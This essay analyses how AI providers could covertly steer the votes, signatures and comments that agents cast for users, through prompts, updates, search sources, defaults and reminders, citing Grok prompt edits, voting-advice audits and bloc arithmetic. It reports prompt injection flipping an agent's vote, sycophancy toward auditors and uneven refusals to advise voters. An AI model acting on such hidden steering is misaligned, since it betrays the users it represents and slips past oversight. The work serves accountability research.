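# How to keep AI providers from steering the votes, petitions and comments of the agents that act for their users

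## What it means for an AI agent to vote, sign or comment for someone

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Most agents combine a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to write and follow instructions, with tools for opening web pages, filling in forms and sending messages. People use agents to shop, book travel and write software. Some have also begun to let agents represent them in shareholder votes, online organisations and experimental deliberations, and a few writers propose the same for public decisions. Delegated political power is the authority a person gives an agent to vote, sign petitions or submit comments to an official body.

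The developer trains the model, the operator builds and runs a product on it, and the user is the person whose vote, signature or comment the agent handles. The developer and operator are often the same company. Here, "provider" means either one, since a user whose vote is cast wrongly seldom cares which of them changed the agent.

Lawyers and AI companies use the word "principal" differently. In law, a principal is the person an agent acts for, such as the owner who sends a broker to sell a house. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) apply this meaning to software, where the human remains the principal and the program exercises authority that the human has delegated. They also warn against mistaking a program's ability to act alone for legal agency, so the comparison with a broker is only an analogy. In AI companies' documents, a principal is anyone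 whose instructions the model follows, including the provider.

The user is the agent's principal in law, and the vote belongs to the user. But the provider can also instruct the agent, before the user has typed a word and without the user's knowledge. A dishonest human broker can betray a few dozen clients. An AI agent, as Komaitis and Chowdhury point out, typically comes from a company that builds and manages it, and that company may run agents for millions of other people. The company could add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything the user says, telling the model to favour candidates who oppose a tax on data centres. Every agent on the service would then lean the same way, but each user would see at most one vote, which is too little to reveal the pattern.

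### Four degrees of delegation

How far such an instruction reaches depends on how much the user has handed over.

1. Advising: the agent informs or recommends, and the user decides and votes. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia graphic designer named Adam Johnson spends hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT.
2. Drafting: the agent writes a text that the user reads, corrects and sends. A farmer might ask for a comment on a proposed water rule, fix two mistakes and submit it.
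3. Casting a vote the user has chosen: a shareholder tells the agent to vote against the chief executive's pay, and the agent finds the form and fills it in.
4. Casting a vote inferred from the user's views: the agent works out from past conversations and past votes what the user would want, and votes without asking.

When an agent only advises, the user can disagree with it but can still be steered. When Johnson wondered whether to bring up his guiding principles, ChatGPT answered that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. He then told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. The chatbot still decides which facts about the candidates to show him. A draft has the same weakness, because a user who strikes out its bad arguments will not notice that a good one is missing.

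When an agent casts a user's vote, steering is hardest to detect if the agent infers what the user wants instead of following an instruction. To change a vote the user has chosen, the provider must make the agent disobey, and any user who can look up the recorded vote will notice at once. Inference is the most convenient form of delegation, but it leaves the user no instruction to compare the vote with. The provider only has to bias the inference, and a user who checks may well believe they might have voted that way.

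### Votes, signatures and comments

A vote counts toward a result, a signature counts toward a threshold, and a comment informs an official. A provider that steers agents could therefore gain something different from each.

Votes count against one another, so a provider has to move enough of them to overcome the real margin. A petition counts only signatures in favor. If it needs 100,000 names to reach the ballot, a citizen who dislikes it can only decline to sign. A provider could get a petition to that threshold by adding names, or keep it below by having agents quietly leave it out of what they offer their users. Comments have no margin or threshold. An official reads them for facts, objections and some sense of who minds, and a provider that slanted a hundred thousand comments would distort that picture without needing to reach any particular number.

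One campaign can involve more than one of these acts. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a citizens' initiative on mass deportation, runs the signature drive in days instead of years, and floods the campaign with invented personas until the measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. The people in this scenario sign and vote for themselves under heavy persuasion, which would be unnecessary if they had delegated both acts to agents.

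### Proposals and practice

People commonly use AI for advice and drafting. Some private bodies also use agents that cast votes, but for public decisions such agents have only been proposed. JPMorgan uses an AI system called Proxy IQ in voting its clients' shares, and some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs, online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens) have AI delegates. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed personal voting agents for DAO members, and researchers have run trials of AI representatives in deliberation.

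*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea of software agents that act for citizens in politics to César Hidalgo. In 2018, he used the term "augmented democracy" for a system between representative and direct democracy, in which software agents would spare citizens the work of judging hundreds of policies. A party offers voters its policies as a bundle, but a personal agent, or "digital twin", could respond to each policy separately.

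Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a similar agent in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. It would start by advising the user on donations, candidates and ballot measures. It need not consult the user when their record makes a position clear, but would ask when unsure. Ballots could then be more frequent, hold hundreds of items and include questions that aren't yes-or-no. In the most far-reaching version, millions of proxies would form a legislature that debates and votes on laws, and users would step in on the issues that matter most to them.

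They mark the later stages as speculation and have serious reservations about them. The proxy might misread its user, misdescribe the question, lean toward the views of the corporation that built it, or be hacked. Their deepest worry applies even to a proxy that works perfectly. People form political opinions by arguing with each other, and a citizen who leaves the arguing to a proxy may lose the habit, or come to accept the proxy's account of their own beliefs.

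Schneier and Sanders suggest that, to avoid misreading the user, the proxy should guess the user's answer to a new question, show the guess, and learn from the correction how often to ask. This is a sound check on honest mistakes but a weak one against a provider, because the software that makes the guesses also chooses which ones to show. A steered agent could claim to be unsure about parking and ask the user, then claim to be confident about taxes and not ask. Requiring it to ask about everything would prevent this, but the user would then have to read the whole ballot.

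Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further and describes a model in which a "democratic swarm" of agents would vote on every bill in place of elected representatives. Each citizen would have an agent that reflects their opinions, moral intuitions and views on spending. Citizens would set how much freedom their agent has and could take over on any matter. Lavi makes the model conditional on first solving the problems of bias, error and safety, then discusses the concerns that would remain.

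One worry is populism, which calls for a constitution that ordinary votes can't easily change and some protection against agents picking up manipulated news. Lavi is relaxed about privacy, arguing that people have grown used to exposing their politics and that the need for anonymity comes from fear of powerful, antidemocratic regimes, which a system that spreads power so widely might remove. That argument is hard to accept as it stands, because the company that runs the agents would itself hold a good deal of power. Lavi comes close to conceding this when discussing the objection that somebody must organise the system centrally and then step aside, which people who acquire power rarely do. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry and grants that it justifies calling the model "speculative" or even "paradoxical". Lavi's only answer is a version of Pascal's wager, that a model nobody develops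 has no chance at all. Open-source AI models offer some hope of doing without the giant companies.

### Public elections and the 2026 midterms

Schneier and Sanders write about a public election that accepts ballots cast by AI agents as a future possibility, as does Lavi, and none of them points to an existing one. Whether any election law already allows this has to be checked country by country, because the rules on proxies, help for disabled voters and remote voting differ. Whether officials would notice such a ballot depends on how people vote. Polling booths and paper ballots physically keep software out, but in an internet election, a server that checks only the voter's credentials could not distinguish a ballot sent by the voter from one sent by an agent holding those credentials.

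Voters in the American midterms of November 2026 reportedly used AI for advice. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the elections. Of that 8%, 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is about 3% of adults, or around eight million people. The estimate is rough because the 40% comes from 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, and the survey closed two weeks before Election Day.

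Other surveys that ask looser questions report larger numbers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites an estimate as high as 40% for the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Many people are reluctant to go further. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of 1,000 adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

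Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the conversation was about judicial races or ballot measures. Voters also told NPR that they turn to chatbots for contests with little news coverage. Voters in those contests have little other information to check a chatbot's answer against, so a provider that wanted to steer votes could do so most easily there, well before anyone lets an agent cast a ballot.

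### Steering, bias, error and attack

Steering means deliberately moving agents' political acts away from what their users want. An agent can also misrepresent its user for other reasons, which call for other remedies.

Bias is a systematic lean that may be unintended. The Princeton researchers found one when they had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions through their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, and one would expect a provider with a favourite party to pull all users toward that party instead. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead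 voters*, reports chatbots recommending candidates, but in the Princeton audit ChatGPT did so outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. This is more worrying than the size of the effect, because deliberate steering could take the same form and a search for open endorsements would miss it.

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues argue in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases in a chatbot could shift the distribution of political beliefs among its users, because it has so many of them.

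Unlike steering, error need not favor one side. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-made voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. Mistakes on that scale are a good reason not to delegate a vote, but random mistakes change a result less than the same number of mistakes that all favor one side. If 100 users split 60 to 40 and every agent has a one-in-ten chance of voting the wrong way, the majority on average loses six votes and gains four, and still wins by 58 to 42. A provider that switched the same number of votes, ten, but took them all from the majority would produce a tie.

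An outside attack comes from someone other than the user or the provider. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a contribution to an online debate, to amplify some opinions or suppress others. The provider and the user both want to stop such attacks, so better security helps them both. The provider's security team can't prevent steering by the provider, because the person who orders it has authorized access to the system.

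The same difficulty limits what companies now promise. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) commits the company to monitoring its models for bias and keeping ChatGPT politically neutral, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes similar work on Claude. Such monitoring can find a bias that the company wants to remove. But a company that finds a bias, likes it and leaves it in place has arguably begun to steer, even without changing any code. An outsider who sees only the votes would have trouble proving it.

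## How a provider can move many agents' votes at once

### The path of one vote

Suppose election law someday lets agents cast ballots, and a city holds a vote on taxing data centres. One user has told her agent over several months that she wants lower electricity bills, dislikes tax breaks for large companies and worries about local jobs. Those views don't settle the question, so the agent has to work out an answer.

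Long before the vote, the developer trained the model on examples of good answers, which shaped how it weighs jobs against bills. The system prompt contains instructions for handling political questions. The developer may have replaced the model with a newer one the week before the vote. When the agent looks up the measure, the provider's search tool determines which pages it finds. The agent then summarizes forty pages of legal text in a paragraph. If it is still unsure, a default rule determines whether it abstains, asks the user or follows somebody's recommendation. Some agents wait for the user to approve the ballot, so a user who never gets the reminder doesn't vote.

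The provider can act at each of these points. What it would cost, and what trace it would leave, is a matter of inference from how such products work, not of measurement:

| Where the provider acts | Cost | Could the user notice? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | High: data, computing time, several specialists | Hardly; the lean looks like ordinary judgement | Training data and logs inside the company |
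| System prompt | Almost nothing: one sentence | Only if the effect is crude or the prompt is public | An edit history, if the company keeps one |
| Model update | Little, if an update is due anyway | She may see a new version name, but not what changed | The old model, while the company keeps it running |
| Choice of sources | Low: a list of preferred or blocked sites | Partly, if the agent shows its sources | Search settings and logs |
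| Summary of the proposal | Low: an instruction on what to stress | Only by reading the original | The summary, if anyone saves it |
| Default rule | Low: one setting | Yes, if the provider discloses it and she looks | Settings and voting records |
| Reminders | Low: a rule for who gets one | Almost never; a missing message is invisible | Message logs |

An operator that rents its model from another company may be unable to train it, but still controls most of the other methods in the table. An investigator would want to check the provider, but the provider holds nearly all the records.

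### Changing the instructions

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, learned how much depends on the system prompt by building his own voting agents. The Free Systems post *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, from his research lab, describes two of them. For the first, Hall and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a statement of his views on how companies should run themselves. He then gave the agent a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report publicly on how its AI might endanger human rights. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. This test covered a single vote, and Hall judged the result himself.

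The second agent imitated ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise investors how to vote. Hall wrote a system prompt setting out ISS's principles, such as accountable boards and executive pay that follows performance, and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4 with 35 real shareholder proposals from recent years. With the right prompt, the agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of them, or at least 32 of the 35. With so few proposals, the true rate could be anywhere from the high seventies to the high nineties. Hall also doesn't report testing the final prompt on new proposals, and the model may have learned some of ISS's positions in training.

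Small changes of wording also shifted the results, and this finding matters more for steering. Stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability" noticeably changed how often the agent agreed with ISS, though Hall doesn't say by how much. Either phrase would look harmless in a system prompt, so a provider could switch to the one it preferred and call the change ordinary editing. Hall concludes that an AI adviser doesn't rid shareholder voting of ideology, because some of the ideology moves into the prompt. He also flipped an agent's vote by planting text in a proposal, but that is an attack by an outsider rather than by the provider.

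The best-known change to a deployed chatbot's instructions was made to Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI uses to reply to users on the social network X. xAI said that somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to.

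xAI said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. The company had an obvious interest in blaming a rogue, but its account is damaging enough if true: one edit, which nobody had approved, changed what the bot told users across the network. People noticed because politics turned up in answers about baseball. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about a particular ballot measure wouldn't give itself away like that.

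In a similar incident in February 2025, Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

In July xAI itself changed Grok's prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. By July 6 xAI had added another instruction, to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder calls such edits a quick and cheap way to shift Grok's answers. The New York Times measured the effect by repeatedly asking Grok questions from an ideology survey. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary of the results, by July 11 xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on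 more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved left.

A general instruction about attitude evidently gives a provider only rough control over a model's answers. An instruction about one named measure might give finer control, though the Times did not test that. In all these cases Grok was answering questions rather than casting ballots, so they show that a provider can centrally change a model's political output, but not that anyone has changed a vote this way.

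Outsiders have some chance of catching such edits. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for detecting ideological bias in a model. The researchers tried it on the prompt xAI had published for Grok 4, which they edited to lean toward a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, real prompts as well as on short artificial ones, though the evidence for long prompts comes from a single edited prompt. Publishing prompts also helps, provided the company actually runs the published version.

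### Replacing the model

A model update changes many things at once, so a political change is easy to miss or explain away. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in early February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both to the first test question and to the first message pressing it to take a position. On the first question, Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of strongly liberal users, and it was also more willing than Grok 3 to take one with conservatives. Grok 4.3 still adapted its stance to conservative users but no longer did so for liberals.

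The audit establishes that Grok's behaviour changed between releases, but not why. No one can now examine the change more closely, because xAI no longer lets the public query Grok 3. A user who suspected that her agent had begun to vote differently after an update would likewise be unable to compare it with the earlier version.

Training is the most expensive channel and probably the hardest to detect. Developers shape a model's values partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, consider the effect of these values on a model's party recommendations almost impossible to trace. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out the values it wants Claude to hold. But Hall, interviewed by Gilson (2026) in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, objects that a company can change such a document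 whenever it likes, so the document restrains neither the model nor the company.

Agents' political views can also drift without the provider doing anything to cause it. In another of Hall's experiments, agents that had to repeat dull, thankless tasks became more critical of capitalism, and the attitude persisted in notes they left for later agents. Hall hasn't yet established whether this affects their work. If it does, a provider accused of steering its agents could plausibly blame drift.

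### Choosing sources and writing summaries

Many agents search the web before they answer, so a provider can influence a vote without changing the model. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran the largest test of voting advice from models with web search, reported in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*. In the last week of Japan's February 2026 lower-house election, they sent 36,300 queries to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each query described an invented voter by sex, region and type of area, usually added one policy view, and asked the model to choose among eleven parties.

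The voter's policy view affected the recommendation far more than any other detail about the voter. Left-leaning views led all five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on several issues. For example, opposition to amending the constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

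Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models could read. The Communist Party's newspaper has a fully open website, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news and public relations, some understandably labelled the party paper as news, since it looks like a newspaper.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every model equally well. Party websites were the main source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. When Grok searched only the web, it relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers. Yet the Grok models swung to the Communists most strongly. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citations don't explain differences between models.

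In the same experiment, the researchers also ran one Grok model with and without posts from X among its search results. With X included, the governing Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 points and the Communists 1.0, while Reiwa gained 1.9. These shifts are small, but they came from changing a single search setting, and nobody had picked the sources to produce a particular result. A provider that did so could presumably cause larger shifts.

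A model can also use the views of its provider's owner as a source. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had to rewrite Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 because the model had been searching for Musk's views before it answered. The new prompt told it to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

A provider could also move votes through the summaries its agents give users, though the evidence for this is indirect. The Princeton audit found a slant in what ChatGPT's answers emphasised. A summary of the data-centre tax could have the same kind of slant, even if every sentence were true, by opening with the jobs at risk and leaving the electricity bills to the last line. The user could detect this by reading the measure, but she uses an agent so that she doesn't have to.

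### Defaults and reminders

A provider can shift a result by making some agents abstain, without changing any vote from yes to no. Suppose an agent votes without asking whenever it is 80% confident of its user's view, and otherwise abstains. If the provider raised that threshold for users who seem likely to favour the data-centre tax, agents would cast fewer votes for the tax, yet every agent would still be following a rule that sounds cautious. A default of voting as somebody recommends, instead of abstaining, is even more powerful, as the rules for silent shareholders illustrate.

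No provider is known to have done this, but models already decline to help some voters more often than others. In the Japanese experiment, GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party in 21% of queries with a right-leaning view and 16% of those with a left-leaning one. It refused in 38% of queries with a right-leaning view on foreign workers. OpenAI may not have intended the difference, but a voting agent that refused in the same pattern would still leave right-leaning voters' ballots blank more often.

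Reminders work in much the same way. An agent that has talked with its user for months has a fair idea of her politics, so its provider could send prompt, accurate reminders to one political group and late ones to another. Wrong information about deadlines would have a similar effect. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots, in which 5.9% of answers about voting logistics contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the report's findings. The study was about accidental errors and gives no reason to suspect that they favoured a party, but it suggests that a few deliberate errors could be hard to tell apart from them.

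### How far chatbots' voting advice already leans

Outsiders have measured chatbots' political lean mostly by testing the advice they give. In October 2025, before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), it gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with the results of two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

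According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Every party contributed the same number of profiles, so an accurate adviser would have spread its choices much more widely. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

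The authority blames the bias on how chatbots work. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggests that they pick whichever party seems a safe choice on the user's side of politics. The bias favored two prominent parties on opposite sides, so it doesn't look deliberate, but it could still give many users with different views the same wrong answer.

Atkinson and Saproza found a lean with a clearer direction. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election, on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them. They left out age, education and other social details, but they say the uploaded files still listed the party each person had voted for, which might have influenced the advice. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. A standard matching formula recommended it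 to 19%, and just under 15% reported having voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70% of voters. On these three issues, Gemini's advice would have given just over half of the voters a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen, and about 12% a worse match.

The formula shows how little it takes to change a recommendation. For each party *j* it adds up

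distance to party *j* = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i* from 1 to 11, zᵢⱼ is the party's position on the same scale according to political scientists, and wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter, from 1 to 5. The party with the smallest total wins. Take a voter at 6 on immigration, with importance 3, and at 3 on climate, with importance 4. Party A stands at 8 and 4, so its distance is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Party B stands at 6 and 6, for a distance of 0 + 4 × 3 = 12, and the voter should choose A. If the software puts A at 9 on immigration instead of 8, A's distance rises to 13 and the advice switches to B. The voter's own answers haven't changed at all.

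Atkinson and Saproza suspect that an innocent error of this kind may explain some of the AfD's surplus, if Gemini rates the centre-right CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Or the AfD may appear more often in the text Gemini was trained on. They can't tell which, nor could they tell if a provider had caused the surplus deliberately. Conventional voting guides have the same weak points. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) cites work on the Swiss guide Smartvote in which seemingly small choices of questions, weights and distance measure substantially changed the recommendations. But such guides usually publish their methods, so critics can check the calculations.

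Many audits have found that language models lean left, but *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds that the lean collapses, and in several cases reverses, when the person asking appears to be conservative. It stays almost the same when the person appears progressive. The models seem to guess who is asking and answer accordingly, so a score from one standard question is a poor guide to what a particular user will get.

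The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that auditors typically query models through the interface that programmers use, which leaves out the consumer product's system instructions, search tools and memory. Such an audit would miss a steering instruction in the product's own prompt. *Polistemics* (2026), which found party-specific patterns in how three models handled the German and Dutch elections of 2025, notes that no standardised audit exists.

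### Whether a provider would want to

A company with customers in every party has a good deal to lose from favouring one of them, so one can object that no sensible provider would take the risk. Hall makes part of this case in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. He argues that no AI company has an interest in advertising its product as a political adviser, because the liability is obvious and a backlash almost guaranteed. (Hall earns consulting income from Meta, among others, but this argument isn't flattering to the industry.) When he asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional race, it declined to recommend anyone and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values.

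This is a good reason to expect little crude steering, but a much weaker reason to expect none, because customers can only leave over something they know about, and most of the channels would be hard for them to see. A company also doesn't always act as a single person. If xAI's explanations are true, people acting without approval made the changes to Grok in February and May 2025, and an employee with strong political views doesn't bear the cost of lost subscriptions.

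A provider's owner may also want its model to lean a certain way. According to FlowingData, Musk has complained that Grok is too "woke" and said in July 2025 that he was working on fixing it. Some customers may welcome that, and Hall recommends that companies offer a range of ideologically different models. This would be fair if users knew what they were choosing, but it becomes steering when a model has a lean they didn't ask for.

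A provider may also care about a few decisions without favouring a party. The tax on data centres and a rule making AI companies liable for their products' mistakes would both directly affect its costs. Steering votes only on such questions would offend fewer customers than backing a party, and an audit that looked for a left or right lean could easily miss it. Protecting its own business in this way seems the most plausible commercial motive for steering, though none of the documented cases involves it.

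Governments can also put pressure on providers. In January 2025, as Miyazaki and Hall note, the White House called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A government that decides what counts as bias can use even an uncontroversial goal like this to push models toward its own opinions, and a company that needs its goodwill may be more willing to agree. But lawmakers can also press providers to explain how they test their models. In Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers asked what tests xAI carries out before it updates Grok, and users of voting agents might want the same information about their own providers.

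The Dutch data protection authority went further and called on providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), interior ministry officials told their minister that the ministry had no means to ban or regulate AI voting guides but had begun talks with the large chatbot providers. These talks may well lead to better products, but they also let a sitting government discuss with a handful of companies what voters will hear about its rivals, so it matters that the ministry reports on the talks to parliament.

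## How large a controlled bloc must be, and limits on its size

How many votes a provider must steer to change a result depends mainly on how evenly everyone else splits. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose studied the simplest case, a yes-or-no question on which every other voter in effect tosses a coin.

Score each yes as +1 and each no as −1. One toss then averages 0, with a variance of 1. The variances of independent tosses add up, so among *n* voters the lead of yes over no has a variance of *n* and a standard deviation of √n. For large *n* it closely follows a bell curve. A bloc of *k* votes decides the result whenever the others' lead, in either direction, is smaller than *k*. The probability of that is about

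P(bloc decides) = 2Φ(k/√n) − 1

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 1,000,000 other voters, √n is 1,000. A bloc of 1,000 votes then decides about 68% of the time and a bloc of 2,000 about 95%, although 2,000 votes are only 0.2% of the total. A bloc of 1,000 that always votes yes raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 84%.

*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman 2003) applies the same formula to people who willingly form a bloc and decide its vote by majority among themselves. In one example, nine people who vote separately each have a 27.3% chance of casting the deciding vote. If five of them form a bloc, each member's chance rises to 37.5%, the four outsiders' chance drops to zero, and the average across all nine falls to 20.8%. A provider's bloc is worse for its members because they have no say in how it votes. If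 one company controlled five of the nine votes, all nine people would have a chance of zero.

### Why real elections take a larger bloc

Real voters don't decide by coin toss, which greatly changes the arithmetic. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi point out in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) that large elections would nearly always be close if people voted at random. With a million voters, the yes side would finish within a tenth of a percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time.

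They checked this against presidential results in the American states from 1960 to 2000. If each voter decided by coin toss, the winner's distance from 50% would shrink in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. The best fit was n^−0.16, a much slower decline. Elections to state legislatures and Congress, and national elections in Europe, also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5.

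The explanation is that a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once. To test this, Gelman and his co-authors removed the national swing from each year's presidential results and randomly grouped the 435 congressional districts into imaginary states. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that a coin-toss model predicts.

A provider's bloc therefore has to grow in proportion to the electorate. Suppose forecasters expect a million other voters to split evenly, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A bloc of 1,000 decides the outcome only if the others' yes share falls within 0.05 points of 50%, which has a probability of about 1.3%. To decide the outcome 68% of the time, the bloc needs 60,000 votes.

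This is reassuring about the average election, but a provider could choose which elections to steer. It can read the polls, and if it operates across a country, it may see hundreds of local contests and ballot measures on the same day. It could steer only those where a few hundred votes might be enough to change the result.

### A worked election

A provider would not usually control all its users' votes outright, since users would notice an agent that ignored them completely. It is more realistic to suppose that it flips a few. The margin between the two sides then moves by

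shift in margin = 2 × a × s × f

where *a* is the share of voters who use voting agents, *s* is the provider's share of those users, and *f* is the fraction of their votes that it flips. The 2 appears because a flipped vote leaves one side and joins the other.

In an election with 10 million voters, 30% of whom use agents, a provider serving 40% of those users would handle 1.2 million votes. If it flipped 3% of them, 36,000 votes would change sides and the margin would move by 72,000 votes, or 0.72 percentage points. That would reverse a result of 50.3% to 49.7%, but not one of 51% to 49%.

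The flipped votes must all come from users who would have voted against the provider's side. If the provider's users divide evenly, it has to flip 6% of the 600,000 on the other side. Its best targets would be people like the user in the data-centre example, whose known views don't settle how they would vote.

Suppressing a vote moves the margin half as much as flipping it, because one side loses a vote and the other gains nothing. If the same 36,000 agents abstained, the margin would move by 36,000 votes, or about 0.36 percentage points. The provider would have to suppress 72,000 votes to match the effect of flipping 36,000. It might still prefer suppression, since a late reminder is easier to explain than a wrong vote.

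The formula counts only people who vote, and agents may be overrepresented among them. Suppose 30% of the electorate have agents that vote for them in every election, while only half of everyone else votes. The agents then cast 30 of every 65 votes, or 46%. Low turnout also favours blocs in DAOs. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of the votes go unused and the smaller holders who take part favour a proposal by two to one. A few large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can still defeat it.

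### Measuring blocs

Any limit on blocs needs a way to measure them, and counting accounts won't do. As Fábrega and colleagues note, one person with 51% of a DAO's tokens can scatter them over many accounts and look like a crowd. Voting-bloc entropy, which Austgen and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, introduced, deals with this by grouping together voters whose interests align across a series of votes. It then measures how evenly voting power is spread over the groups. In the simplest version,

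voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of the votes)

The figure is 0 for a bloc with every vote, 1 for a bloc with half and 2 for a bloc with a quarter. Splitting tokens among new accounts doesn't change the figure, because the accounts still belong to one bloc.

In the worked election, if each provider's users count as a bloc and everyone else votes separately, the largest bloc has 12% of all votes and the entropy is 3.1. If all the agents ran on one model that its developer could steer, the largest bloc would have 30% and the entropy would fall to 1.7.

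Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate blocs from voting records. They tested this on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a trial vote on each proposal to build agreement and then a binding one. Entropy fell from 0.78 in the trial votes to 0.66 in the binding votes, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from roughly 58% to 63%. This fits the expectation that blocs are larger in binding votes. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one organisation.

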